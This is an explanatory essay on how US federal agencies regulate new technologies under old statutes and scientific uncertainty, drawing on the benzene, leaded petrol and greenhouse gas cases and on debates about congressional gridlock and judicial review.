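# How agencies regulate new technologies under old statutes and uncertain science

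## The problem: old statutes, new technologies and uncertain science

In the United States, federal agencies regulate drugs, chemicals, power plants, aircraft, telephone networks and many other technologies that can hurt people. Congress gives them this power by statute, usually with a particular problem in mind. The law professors Adler and Walker (2020) stress in *Delegation and Time* that an agency can issue rules, run programmes or enforce the law only as far as a statute allows.

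The problem begins when a technology arrives that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the statute. Few people have used the technology for long, so there is little evidence about its harms, and companies may already be selling it. Congress often fails to amend the statute in time to matter, so officials who expect no amendment have to work with the existing law. They must then decide what to do under scientific uncertainty, meaning missing or conflicting evidence about whether, how badly or how often the technology does harm.

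### What an agency can do, and who can stop it

DeMuth's *Can the Administrative State Be Tamed?* (2016) describes three bodies of law that govern the choice: the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets procedures for nearly all agencies; the statutes that create individual regulatory programmes; and the court decisions that interpret both.

Within those limits an agency usually has several tools. It can make a rule, which binds everyone it covers, much as a statute would. It can issue guidance, which states its views or plans. Guidance does not itself bind the public, but companies tend to follow it because the agency may later inspect or sue them. An agency can also decide case by case, by granting or refusing a licence or by penalising one firm. Most older agencies worked this way. According to the Hudson Institute's *Congress Incongruous*, those that Congress created around 1970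 instead wrote their own rules, often for the whole economy. Where the statute allows, an agency can also demand information from companies or grant an exemption, which lets someone depart from a rule, usually on conditions and in limited numbers or for a limited time. Finally, an agency can decide to do nothing, which seldom leaves much of a written record.

Rules carry the most force and take the most work. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the standard procedure, staff gather evidence and draft a proposal. If the rule is important enough, they estimate its costs and benefits and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can press for changes. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments from anyone. Staff must answer the significant comments and publish a final rule with their reasons, often after a second round at OIRA.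 Congress can still cancel a new rule by simple majorities in both chambers if the president agrees. It canceled 14 major rules from the end of the Obama administration this way, by Adler and Walker's count.

Lawsuits come next. Anyone the rule concretely injures can challenge it. In practice, that includes the companies that must comply, as well as states, unions and consumer or environmental groups that wanted a stricter rule. They may argue that the agency skipped a required step, lacked the power under the statute, or reasoned badly. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts check whether the agency weighed the relevant factors and explained its decision. People can also petition for a rule and sue if the agency refuses, but courts defer far more to an agency's decision not to act.

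This procedure suits problems that officials already understand. Hurwitz and Manne (2020) argue in *Regulating into Uncertainty* that agencies rarely, if ever, have enough information to get a rule right when they regulate. They also warn that a court may strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency openly bases it on uncertain information. This risk gives officials a reason to sound more certain than they are.

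### Three kinds of uncertainty

Disputes over new technologies tend to lump together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

The familiar kind of uncertainty is about harm, such as whether a substance causes cancer, at what dose, and in how many people. Studies can narrow this uncertainty, given money and time.

Uncertainty about the technology's path concerns what engineers will build next, who will buy it and how they will use it. Studying the current product helps only a little, because future versions do not exist yet. Hurwitz and Manne borrow the economist Jack Wiseman's point that the future is not merely unknown but "indeterminate" when a decision is made.

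Uncertainty about the statute concerns whether the words Congress wrote cover a new technology at all, a question for lawyers and ultimately for judges.

Tobacco shows how separate these questions can be. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by interpreting "drug" to include nicotine. Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, describe how the agency investigated the industry, exposed its manipulation of nicotine levels and assembled new science on addiction. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the country's gravest threat to public health but ruled that the Act did not cover it. Another study of nicotine would not have changed that conclusion, because Congress had known for decades that smoking was unhealthy and had passed several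 laws about it without giving the FDA authority over tobacco.

The evidence still mattered in Congress, which gave the FDA express power over tobacco in 2009. Freeman and Spence doubt that Congress would have done so without the agency's investigation.

Statutory reach has since become a harder question for agencies. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* describes the doctrine as requiring Congress to indicate clearly that an agency has the power to decide a major question.

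### Acting too early and acting too late

An agency can regulate a new technology too early or too late. If it acts too early, it writes rules for the technology as it looks today. Those rules can lock in one design or business model and keep better ones off the market, and nobody counts the products that never appeared. Hurwitz and Manne make this argument most strongly. Their economic tradition treats the market as the best way to discover information, which influences how much they fear regulation, but lock-in is a danger even if one doesn't share their view of markets.

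If the agency waits too long for better evidence, people get hurt in the meantime and the industry becomes entrenched. It gains workers, investors, customers and lobbyists, until it can block the regulation that the evidence now supports.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the two errors together in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, he argued, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

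The pacing problem is the related idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as little more than a restatement of it. The two overlap but seem worth distinguishing. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, but even one that could pass a law overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because its members would not yet know what to forbid.

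*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests that the dilemma is less binding in practice than its starkest version implies. It reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags behind innovation but often catches up. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. Control worked especially well in two kinds of case. In the first, the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits pollutants whose chemistry is already understood. In the second, which includes nuclear power and civil aviation, risks were hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build in layers of redundancy and share what they learned from failures.

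However, according to the article, catching up works only if no natural system collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag. The article also identifies three kinds of risk that stay hard to manage: those that work through a newly identified mechanism, those that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI closely fits the last description.

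Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping decisions easy to correct, holding several technical options open, and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but neglect these remedies. Adaptive regulation, which its designers expect to revise as evidence arrives, takes a similar approach. But an agency can change course only within the powers it has, so much depends on whether Congress will ever change them.

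### Why Congress stopped updating its laws

Officials have long put old statutes to new uses. Michael Herz gives an example in Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 banned throwing refuse into navigable waters where it might get in the way of ships. In 1970 President Nixon stretched that provision to create a permit scheme for water pollution. The scheme never quite took hold, but two years later Congress replaced it with a proper permit programme in the Clean Water Act.

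Freeman and Spence argue that this second step has largely disappeared. Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970 and made major amendments to it in 1977 and 1990. When Freeman and Spence wrote in 2014, Congress had not passed a major environmental statute for nearly 25 years. They compare its responses to two oil spills. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which set new rules for tankers and created a new liability scheme. After the far larger Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Congress did not change the regulatory and liability system, although a presidential commission had called for reform.

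Freeman and Spence attribute the deadlock to polarisation. If the 100 senators are lined up from left to right and a bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a bill that moves policy to the right passes only if at least 60 senators stand to the right of the existing policy. A bill that moves it to the left needs 60 senators on the left. Any existing policy between the 41st and the 60th senator is therefore stuck, and political scientists call this stretch the gridlock interval. The interval is short when the middle of the chamber is crowded with moderates. When the parties have split into two equal groups far apart, the 41st and 60th senators belong to different groups, and nearly everything between the parties is stuck. Freeman and Spence cite voting data in which moderates fell from more than 30 per cent of each chamber in 1970 to less than 10 per cent. They argue that only a crisis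 that voters feel, such as the financial crash behind the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, reliably breaks the deadlock.

Not everyone accepts the diagnosis. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) agree that polarisation has done damage but trace the problem to a broader weakening of congressional committees' capacity to process information about policy problems. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, disputes the usual inference from the falling number of laws and looks instead at what the statutes contain. Congress has also updated some old statutes. Freeman and Spence listed the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 among those that needed updating, and Congress revised it in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. But that took forty years, and an agency facing a new chemical in 1995 could not have planned around it.

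### How agencies behave when no new law is coming

Freeman and Spence find that when Congress is not functioning, agencies expand their reach in some places and deliberately shrink it in others, with the courts, the White House and what remains of congressional oversight in mind.

Their two main cases are the Environmental Protection Agency's work on greenhouse gases and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) regulation of interstate electricity sales. FERC acts under a 1935 statute that requires rates to be "just and reasonable". Congress wrote that phrase with monopoly utilities in mind, but FERC used it to let competitive markets set wholesale prices, without clear authorisation from Congress. In 2011 FERC ordered market operators to pay customers for cutting their electricity use, on certain conditions, at the same price that generators received for producing it. A federal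 appeals court struck down that order in 2014, and the Supreme Court restored it in 2016.

In the same years, FERC was more cautious in other areas. It made utilities separate generation from transmission in interstate markets but left retail markets to the states. It encouraged but never required states to join regional grid organisations, and it dropped a plan for a standard market design. Other agencies have declined to stretch their statutes at all. The Fish and Wildlife Service could have argued that the Endangered Species Act obliges federal agencies to limit greenhouse gases when they permit oil wells, because melting ice threatens polar bears. It did not, apparently because linking one well to one bear's survival was too difficult.

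Freeman and Spence attribute this caution to the number of people who can punish an agency. Congressional committees can hold hearings and threaten budgets. OIRA tends to push for weaker rules, even under presidents who favour regulation. Career lawyers remember past defeats, and an agency has a reputation to protect with the few judges it repeatedly appears before. The president matters most. An agency moves boldly when its mission fits the White House agenda and struggles when they conflict.

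Freeman and Spence's account is persuasive, but it rests on two agencies in neighbouring fields, which they chose because they know them best. Both agencies had a president who broadly wanted them to act. An agency may behave differently when the evidence is poor and the White House isn't pressing it to act. Such cases are also harder to study, since an agency that quietly drops a problem leaves less of a record than one that publishes a rule.

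Freeman and Spence conclude from this behaviour that if judges reject an agency's reading of an old statute in the hope that Congress will decide, and Congress cannot, the judges have in effect chosen the status quo, possibly for decades and with great harm. They therefore urged courts to defer to agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine, which had judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. Waiting for Congress can still do this harm, but agencies now face a greater risk that a court will read an old law differently.

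### The case against old delegations

Adler and Walker object to the age of the powers Congress has given agencies, whereas critics of the administrative state usually object that Congress has given them too much power. When an agency applies a decades-old statute to a new problem, the Congress that passed the statute may never have considered the problem, and the present Congress might not vote for the action. The agency may then be acting without majority support from either Congress. Adler and Walker note that the major questions doctrine does little about this because courts applying it consider the size of a power and give little weight to its age.

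One of their examples is the Federal Communications Commission's first attempt to regulate how internet providers treat traffic. Its 2010 order relied on a 1934 statute that Congress had last substantially revised in 1996, before the first Wi-Fi standard and Google. Another is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which President Trump invoked in 2019 when he announced tariffs on Mexico over migration. Pierce (2020), replying to the article, agrees completely and would extend the concern to other old grants of power to presidents, such as the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

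By one rough measure, agencies now make more federal law than Congress does. They issued 3,410 final rules in 2015 and 3,853 in 2016, while the Congress that sat in those two years enacted 329 laws.

Postell has suggested that reinterpreting an old statute lets people today update laws written by earlier generations, which sounds more democratic rather than less. Adler and Walker answer that a new reading may well match current opinion polls, but no elected legislature has debated it, voted on it or taken the blame for it. Freeman and Spence had already given the other side's best reply. They argued that today's Congress has no special claim to say what an old statute means until it passes a new one, and that meanwhile the agency holds the authority an elected Congress gave it.

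So the disagreement is largely over what should happen while Congress does not act. Adler and Walker want Congress to renew regulatory statutes regularly, in some cases with sunset clauses under which powers lapse unless it does. They would set different deadlines for different programmes, and accept that some should have none. In their sketch for the Clean Air Act, whose formal authorisation expired in 1998, existing rules would stay in force but the Environmental Protection Agency could issue no new ones until Congress renewed the Act.

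Their own examples give mixed evidence on whether this would work. Congress has renewed the FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies every five years, adjusting the programme as it goes, because a lapse would mean layoffs and slower drug approvals. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authorisation expired in 2013, and Congress kept funding the agency without renewing it. The companies that pay the drug fees want the programme to continue, an advantage that most regulation lacks. A company restrained by a statute would have good reason to want the deadline to pass without a renewal.

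## Workplace benzene: how much evidence an agency needs before it acts

An agency that relies on an old statute must persuade a court that it had enough evidence to act. How much evidence it needs depends first on the statute's wording. The leading American case concerns benzene, a liquid that evaporates easily and is used in motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides. American industry produced about 11 billion pounds of it in 1976, and more than a million workers breathed it on the job.

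Doctors had long known that high concentrations of benzene damage the blood-forming organs. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. Over the next few years, evidence built up that benzene also causes leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, but nearly all of it came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 ppm.

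### The 1978 rule

Under OSHA's general policy for carcinogens, officials presumed that no dose of a known carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and they set the limit as low as the affected industries could bear. So when OSHA proposed a limit of 1 ppm in 1977, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

There was little evidence that benzene was harmful below 10 ppm. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who worked in the 1940s at two Ohio plants making Pliofilm, a rubber-based film. NIOSH's first report wrongly put exposures there at 15 ppm or less, and OSHA later conceded that it could not tie the extra deaths to any particular level. Only a Dow Chemical study pointed to harm below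 10 ppm. Three of Dow's 594 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers warned against treating this as proof, because the three had probably handled other carcinogens and because no workers with much heavier benzene exposure had died of leukaemia.

An industry witness used a dose-response curve, which relates the size of an exposure to the probability of harm, to estimate that the tighter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate and offered none of its own, concluding only that the number of cancers prevented "may be appreciable". It issued the rule in February 1978. OSHA estimated that industry would spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs, and that 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

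### What "safe" meant to the Supreme Court

The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court set the rule aside. In July 1980 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality of four.

Two provisions of the Act were in dispute. Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, requires the Secretary of Labor to rely on "the best available evidence" and choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no worker's health is materially impaired, even after a working life of regular exposure. Section 3(8) defines a standard for any kind of hazard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Nobody had shown any dose of benzene to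 be safe, so the government argued that section 6(b)(5) required the lowest feasible limit. On this view, section 3(8) added almost nothing.

Stevens started with section 3(8), which defines a standard in terms of safe workplaces. A rule must meet that definition before anyone asks how strict it should be. He reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe even though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find that exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk and that a change would reduce it before section 6(b)(5) required the agency to choose the most protective feasible limit. OSHA had made no such finding, and its long explanation of the rule did not cite section 3(8).

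Stevens also worried that the government's reading gave OSHA too much power. NIOSH had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and under that reading OSHA could have imposed enormous costs to control any proven one, however small the risk. He thought the Constitution might not let Congress give an agency so much discretion. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought it did not, and would have struck down the key sentence of section 6(b)(5) because Congress had avoided choosing between lives and money.

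Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Stevens left OSHA to decide where a risk became significant within this millionfold range. Chief Justice Burger, who joined the opinion, wrote of the duty to quantify, "Precisely what this means is difficult to say."

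Although OSHA lost, it did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it could err on the side of overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. It could also order air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit later if the tests showed that it was too high. Only three justices signed this part of the opinion, because Justice Powell did not join it. A risk of one in a thousand nevertheless became the benchmark for workplace cancer risks.

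### The dissent

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that a general definition had overridden Congress's specific command to ensure that "no employee" would suffer material harm. OSHA had found that benzene was dangerous at low levels, that less exposure meant less risk, and that the industries could afford the change, and the Court had set aside none of those findings. OSHA had no estimate of how many lives the rule would save, but in Marshall's view the Act did not require one.

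Marshall also explained why the evidence was missing. Leukaemia caused by benzene can take anywhere from two to more than twenty years to appear, and longer at low doses. Few employers had measured past exposures, and the 10 ppm limit was itself only a few years old. He therefore expected no direct evidence on exposures between 1 and 10 ppm for the foreseeable future, and he thought the ruling left workers to bear the uncertainty in the meantime. Congress could reverse the ruling, but workers would have to win again what they had won in 1970, which is a heavy burden with the Congress that Freeman and Spence describe.

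Marshall also doubted that the required number would mean much, because any curve that runs from high doses down to low ones rests on assumptions that nobody can yet test. He thought demanding a number would either paralyse the Secretary or "force him to deceive the public" with speculation. Stevens replied that OSHA had refused to estimate the risk, partly because it believed that nothing less than absolute safety would do. Stevens has the stronger case on the record, since OSHA had written that it must choose the most protective level in any event. But Marshall correctly predicted that OSHA might be able to issue exactly the same rule if it made a rough estimate on conservative assumptions.

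### The same limit, with numbers

OSHA proposed a 1 ppm limit again in 1985. According to comments NIOSH filed, OSHA's first question was now whether the limit would substantially reduce a significant risk.

Better evidence was available by the time OSHA decided. In 1978 nobody had managed to induce leukaemia in laboratory animals with benzene. A government study published in 1986 found clear evidence that benzene caused cancer in rats and mice, mostly in other parts of the body, at doses roughly comparable to the old limit. Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, recalls presenting the dose comparison to OSHA for the United Auto Workers.

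The human data also improved. In April 1987 Rinsky and colleagues published *Benzene and leukemia*, a new analysis of the Pliofilm workers. They estimated each worker's past exposure from old air samples and interpolated where samples were missing, which got around the obstacle Marshall had described. They measured exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years worked.

| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Leukaemia deaths compared with the expected rate |
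| --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 1.1 times |
| 40 to 199 | 3.2 times |
| 200 to 399 | 11.9 times |
| 400 or more | 66.4 times |

A 45-year career at the old limit of 10 ppm adds up to 450 ppm-years of exposure, in the highest band. At 1 ppm the total is 45 ppm-years, near the bottom of the band just above the one with a normal leukaemia rate. The rates for each band are rough because leukaemia is rare. For the whole group, the rate was 3.4 times that expected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.4.

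In September 1987, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again set the limit at 1 ppm, with a 5 ppm ceiling for short exposures. According to Mirer, OSHA predicted ten deaths per thousand workers even at the new limit. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the old limit implied about a hundred deaths per thousand, a hundred times the risk that Stevens had said a reasonable person might act on. OSHA did not go below 1 ppm because it judged that no lower limit was feasible. It did not have to show that the benefits outweighed the costs, because the Supreme Court had ruled in its 1981 cotton dust decision that the Act requires no such comparison.

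Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated how many deaths the nine-year delay would cause. They combined the number of exposed workers in seven occupational categories with dose-response data from three studies, and concluded that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The industry witness's estimate would have implied about three cancer deaths over nine years.

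Even the low end is therefore ten times the industry figure, although the two methods aren't strictly comparable. The high end is 16 times the low end, so the estimate depends heavily on which study is used. The total also includes about 370 people who breathed more than 10 ppm, which the old rule already forbade. The Court caused only part of the delay, since OSHA took five years after the ruling to propose a replacement.

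OSHA has not changed its benzene limit since 1987, and it still relied on its finding from that year in a 2025 proposal on benzene respirators. NIOSH recommends a limit of 0.1 ppm, and Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Revising the Benzene Threshold Exposure Limit* (2022) describes a proposal by an association of industrial hygienists for 0.02 ppm.

### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

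Four years before the benzene ruling, another court had let an agency act on evidence that was also incomplete. Refiners had added lead to petrol for half a century to stop engines knocking. Section 211(c)(1)(A) of the Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Congress had lead in mind, and according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, Representative Staggers assured a colleague on the House floor that the provision would let the government order the removal of lead from petrol.

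In 1973 EPA told refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large amounts. But people also absorb it from food, water and old paint, and EPA could not isolate the share that came from car exhaust or point to anyone it had made ill. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued, and a three-judge panel struck the rule down in January 1975. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required EPA to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

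In *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full court voted five to four to reverse the panel. Judge Skelly Wright began from the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A person can be in danger without ever coming to harm, so EPA could act against a risk before anyone proved an injury. The worse the harm, the less likely it had to be, and a small chance of grave harm could suffice. EPA could draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and projections from imperfect data, without "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". In 1977 Congress endorsed this reading by changing the statute's wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

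### How the words set the burden

Under both statutes the agency had to justify its rule, and in both cases most of the evidence came from doses higher than those at issue. The cases differed partly in what each agency had to prove. "Endanger" describes a threat, so EPA could meet that standard by showing that harm was possible and serious. Stevens took "safe" to describe a workplace's present state, so OSHA had to show that the existing limit probably exposed workers to a significant risk.

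The statutes also differed in how much discretion an agency had once it met the threshold for acting. EPA could decide whether to regulate a danger it had found, and how strictly, while OSHA had to choose the most protective feasible standard once it was entitled to regulate a toxic substance. A low threshold would have committed OSHA to the strictest feasible limit for every carcinogen, which helps explain why the plurality insisted on a more demanding one.

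Congress can also put the burden on companies. Stevens pointed to the federal pesticide law, which requires manufacturers to show that their products remain safe. If the 1970 Act had worked that way, the gap in the benzene data would have counted against industry. But the outcomes also depended on how the justices read the wording. Marshall noted that phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" are routine in regulatory statutes, and that no court had read so much into one before. One vote decided each case, so a slightly different Court might have reached the opposite result in both.

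### Reasons, predictions and imperfect data

An agency that meets the statute's threshold must still survive a court's review of its reasoning. The Supreme Court gave the modern account of arbitrary-and-capricious review in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal officials had required car makers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped the requirement before it took effect. The agency said it could no longer be sure of the benefits because manufacturers planned to fit mostly belts that owners could detach.

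The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency failed this test because it never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court added that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty", but must explain what is uncertain and why that supports its choice. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule, so uncertainty does not excuse careless deregulation.

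Seidenfeld (1997), in *Demystifying Deossification*, explains that under this kind of review an agency cannot know in advance which issues a court will want it to analyse at length, so staff prepare detailed analysis even of matters they consider peripheral. That work contributes to ossification, the slowing of rulemaking.

In the same month as *State Farm*, the Court deferred to an agency's prediction in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once the repository was sealed. Nobody could test the assumption because no permanent repository existed. The Court upheld it unanimously. Justice O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers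 of science". It helped that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and had offset the assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere.

In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court extended this tolerance to ordinary gaps in data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had relaxed limits on owning several newspapers and broadcast stations in one market. An appeals court objected that the FCC knew too little about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC. The agency's data were far from perfect, but it had asked the public for better evidence and received little, and the Administrative Procedure Act imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies.

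In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that the Surface Transportation Board had studied the environmental effects of an 88-mile railway in Utah too narrowly. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges should give agencies substantial deference on how detailed such a study must be and how far it should trace indirect effects. The law at issue requires an agency to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate what it then decides, so it is less certain how strongly the opinion applies to rules that impose heavy costs on companies. The Court also said this deference does not extend to the meaning of a statute, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024).

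*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how an agency can treat uncertainty when Congress puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the 2009 tobacco law, the maker of a new product must show that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA rejected applications for flavoured e-cigarette liquids because the makers lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk to young people. The makers argued that earlier FDA guidance had suggested long-term studies were unnecessary. The Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with that guidance, and sent the case back on a narrower point. It also restated the rule that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider those who relied on the old position. An agency that does so can demand more evidence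 as it learns more.

### Policy in the language of science

Courts that defer most to scientific judgement give agencies a reason to present all their decisions as scientific. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that agencies exaggerate how far science determines a standard because a technical finding is harder for judges, politicians and the public to attack than a policy choice.

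Wagner's *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) breaks a typical standard into steps to show where the choices are hidden. Officials who want to limit a pollutant in drinking water must first decide how much risk to tolerate, perhaps one cancer per million people. An experiment can establish the dose that gives tumours to half the mice, but it cannot settle whether to count benign tumours, how to project from high doses to low ones, or how to apply results from mice to people. Wagner finds few examples of agencies relying on unsound studies. She objects that they blur the line between the studies and their own choices, so outsiders cannot tell what to argue about.

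This is close to what Marshall feared in 1980. OSHA's figure of ten deaths per thousand rested on choices like these, and it helped the 1987 rule survive. But some agencies have been open about what they did not know and still won in the Supreme Court, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 and the FCC in 2021. These few victories are little evidence, though, of how cautious agency lawyers are in routine cases.

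In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), Adrian Vermeule, also a law professor, offers a way to make it safer for agencies to be candid. He considers cases in which nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. The evidence may then give an agency no reason to prefer one option over another within some range, but the agency still has good reason to choose one, because waiting is also a choice and more research may cost too much. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason supports it, but it is still rational. Vermeule says even flipping a coin can be rational in such a case. If courts accepted this, an agency could admit that the evidence gave it no reason to prefer any particular limit between, say, 0.5 and 2 ppm, and that it chose 1 ppm because it had to choose.

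An agency could abuse such a rule by declaring the evidence exhausted too soon, and it could use the same argument to defend doing nothing as easily as acting. Vermeule would therefore let courts ask whether the agency tried hard enough to gather information, but he would have them defer on that too when nobody can say what more research would yield. OSHA would have had a hard time with that question in the benzene case, because the air samples behind the 1987 analysis of the Pliofilm workers already existed when it issued its first rule.

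## Greenhouse gases: how far an old statute can reach

Lawyers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether EPA has any power to regulate greenhouse gases. In the benzene dispute, by contrast, nobody questioned OSHA's authority over the chemical in factories, and the parties argued only about proof. Greenhouse gases, chiefly the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and natural gas, trap heat in the atmosphere. When Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970, it was thinking mostly of smog, soot and poisons such as lead. Much of the disagreement has been about what the Act means by "air pollutant".

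Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act defines an air pollutant as any air pollution agent, including any physical, chemical or biological substance that enters the outdoor air. Its definition of welfare includes effects on weather and climate.

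### EPA's refusal and the duty to decide

In 1998 EPA's general counsel wrote that carbon dioxide was an air pollutant within the agency's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), 19 organisations petitioned EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in August 2003, under a new president and a new general counsel, who had concluded that the Act did not cover climate change. Congress had paid for climate research since 1978 but had never told an agency to cut emissions. EPA inferred that Congress did not want it to regulate them, reasoning much as the Supreme Court had about tobacco.

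EPA added that it would not act even if it had the power. It quoted a 2001 report in which the National Research Council wrote that a causal link between greenhouse gases and the warming of the 20th century could not be "unequivocally established". It also preferred voluntary programmes and worried that American car standards would weaken the president's bargaining position in climate talks with developing countries.

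Massachusetts, 11 other states and several other petitioners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had written the benzene plurality, wrote for the majority that the Act's definition of "air pollutant" plainly covered carbon dioxide. He took the broad wording as a deliberate effort to keep the Act from going out of date, even though the Congresses that wrote it might not have foreseen global warming. He distinguished the tobacco case on the ground that authority over cigarettes would have obliged the FDA to ban them, which Congress clearly did not want, whereas EPA would only have to set emission standards and could consider cost and the time car makers needed.

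Stevens then rejected EPA's reasons for waiting. The Act asks for the Administrator's judgment on whether a pollutant contributes to dangerous air pollution, so diplomatic concerns could not justify delay. EPA could decline to act if it found no danger, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. Uncertainty would excuse EPA only if it was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned judgment, and a preference for waiting because of "some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant. EPA could still reach either conclusion, but it could not leave the question open just because it disliked the likely answer.

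Justice Scalia (2007), dissenting in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, replied that the Act sets no deadline for the Administrator to make a judgment, so EPA could delay it for any sensible reason. He also thought the majority's definition of air pollutant was so broad that it would include Frisbees. He would have accepted EPA's view that "air pollution" means impurities in the air near the ground, not a gas that accumulates throughout the atmosphere. EPA made a version of that last argument again in 2026.

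### The endangerment finding of 2009

In 2008, EPA under President George W. Bush asked for public comment but did not decide whether greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare. It warned that regulating them under the Clean Air Act could "touch every household in the land". President Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding in December 2009.

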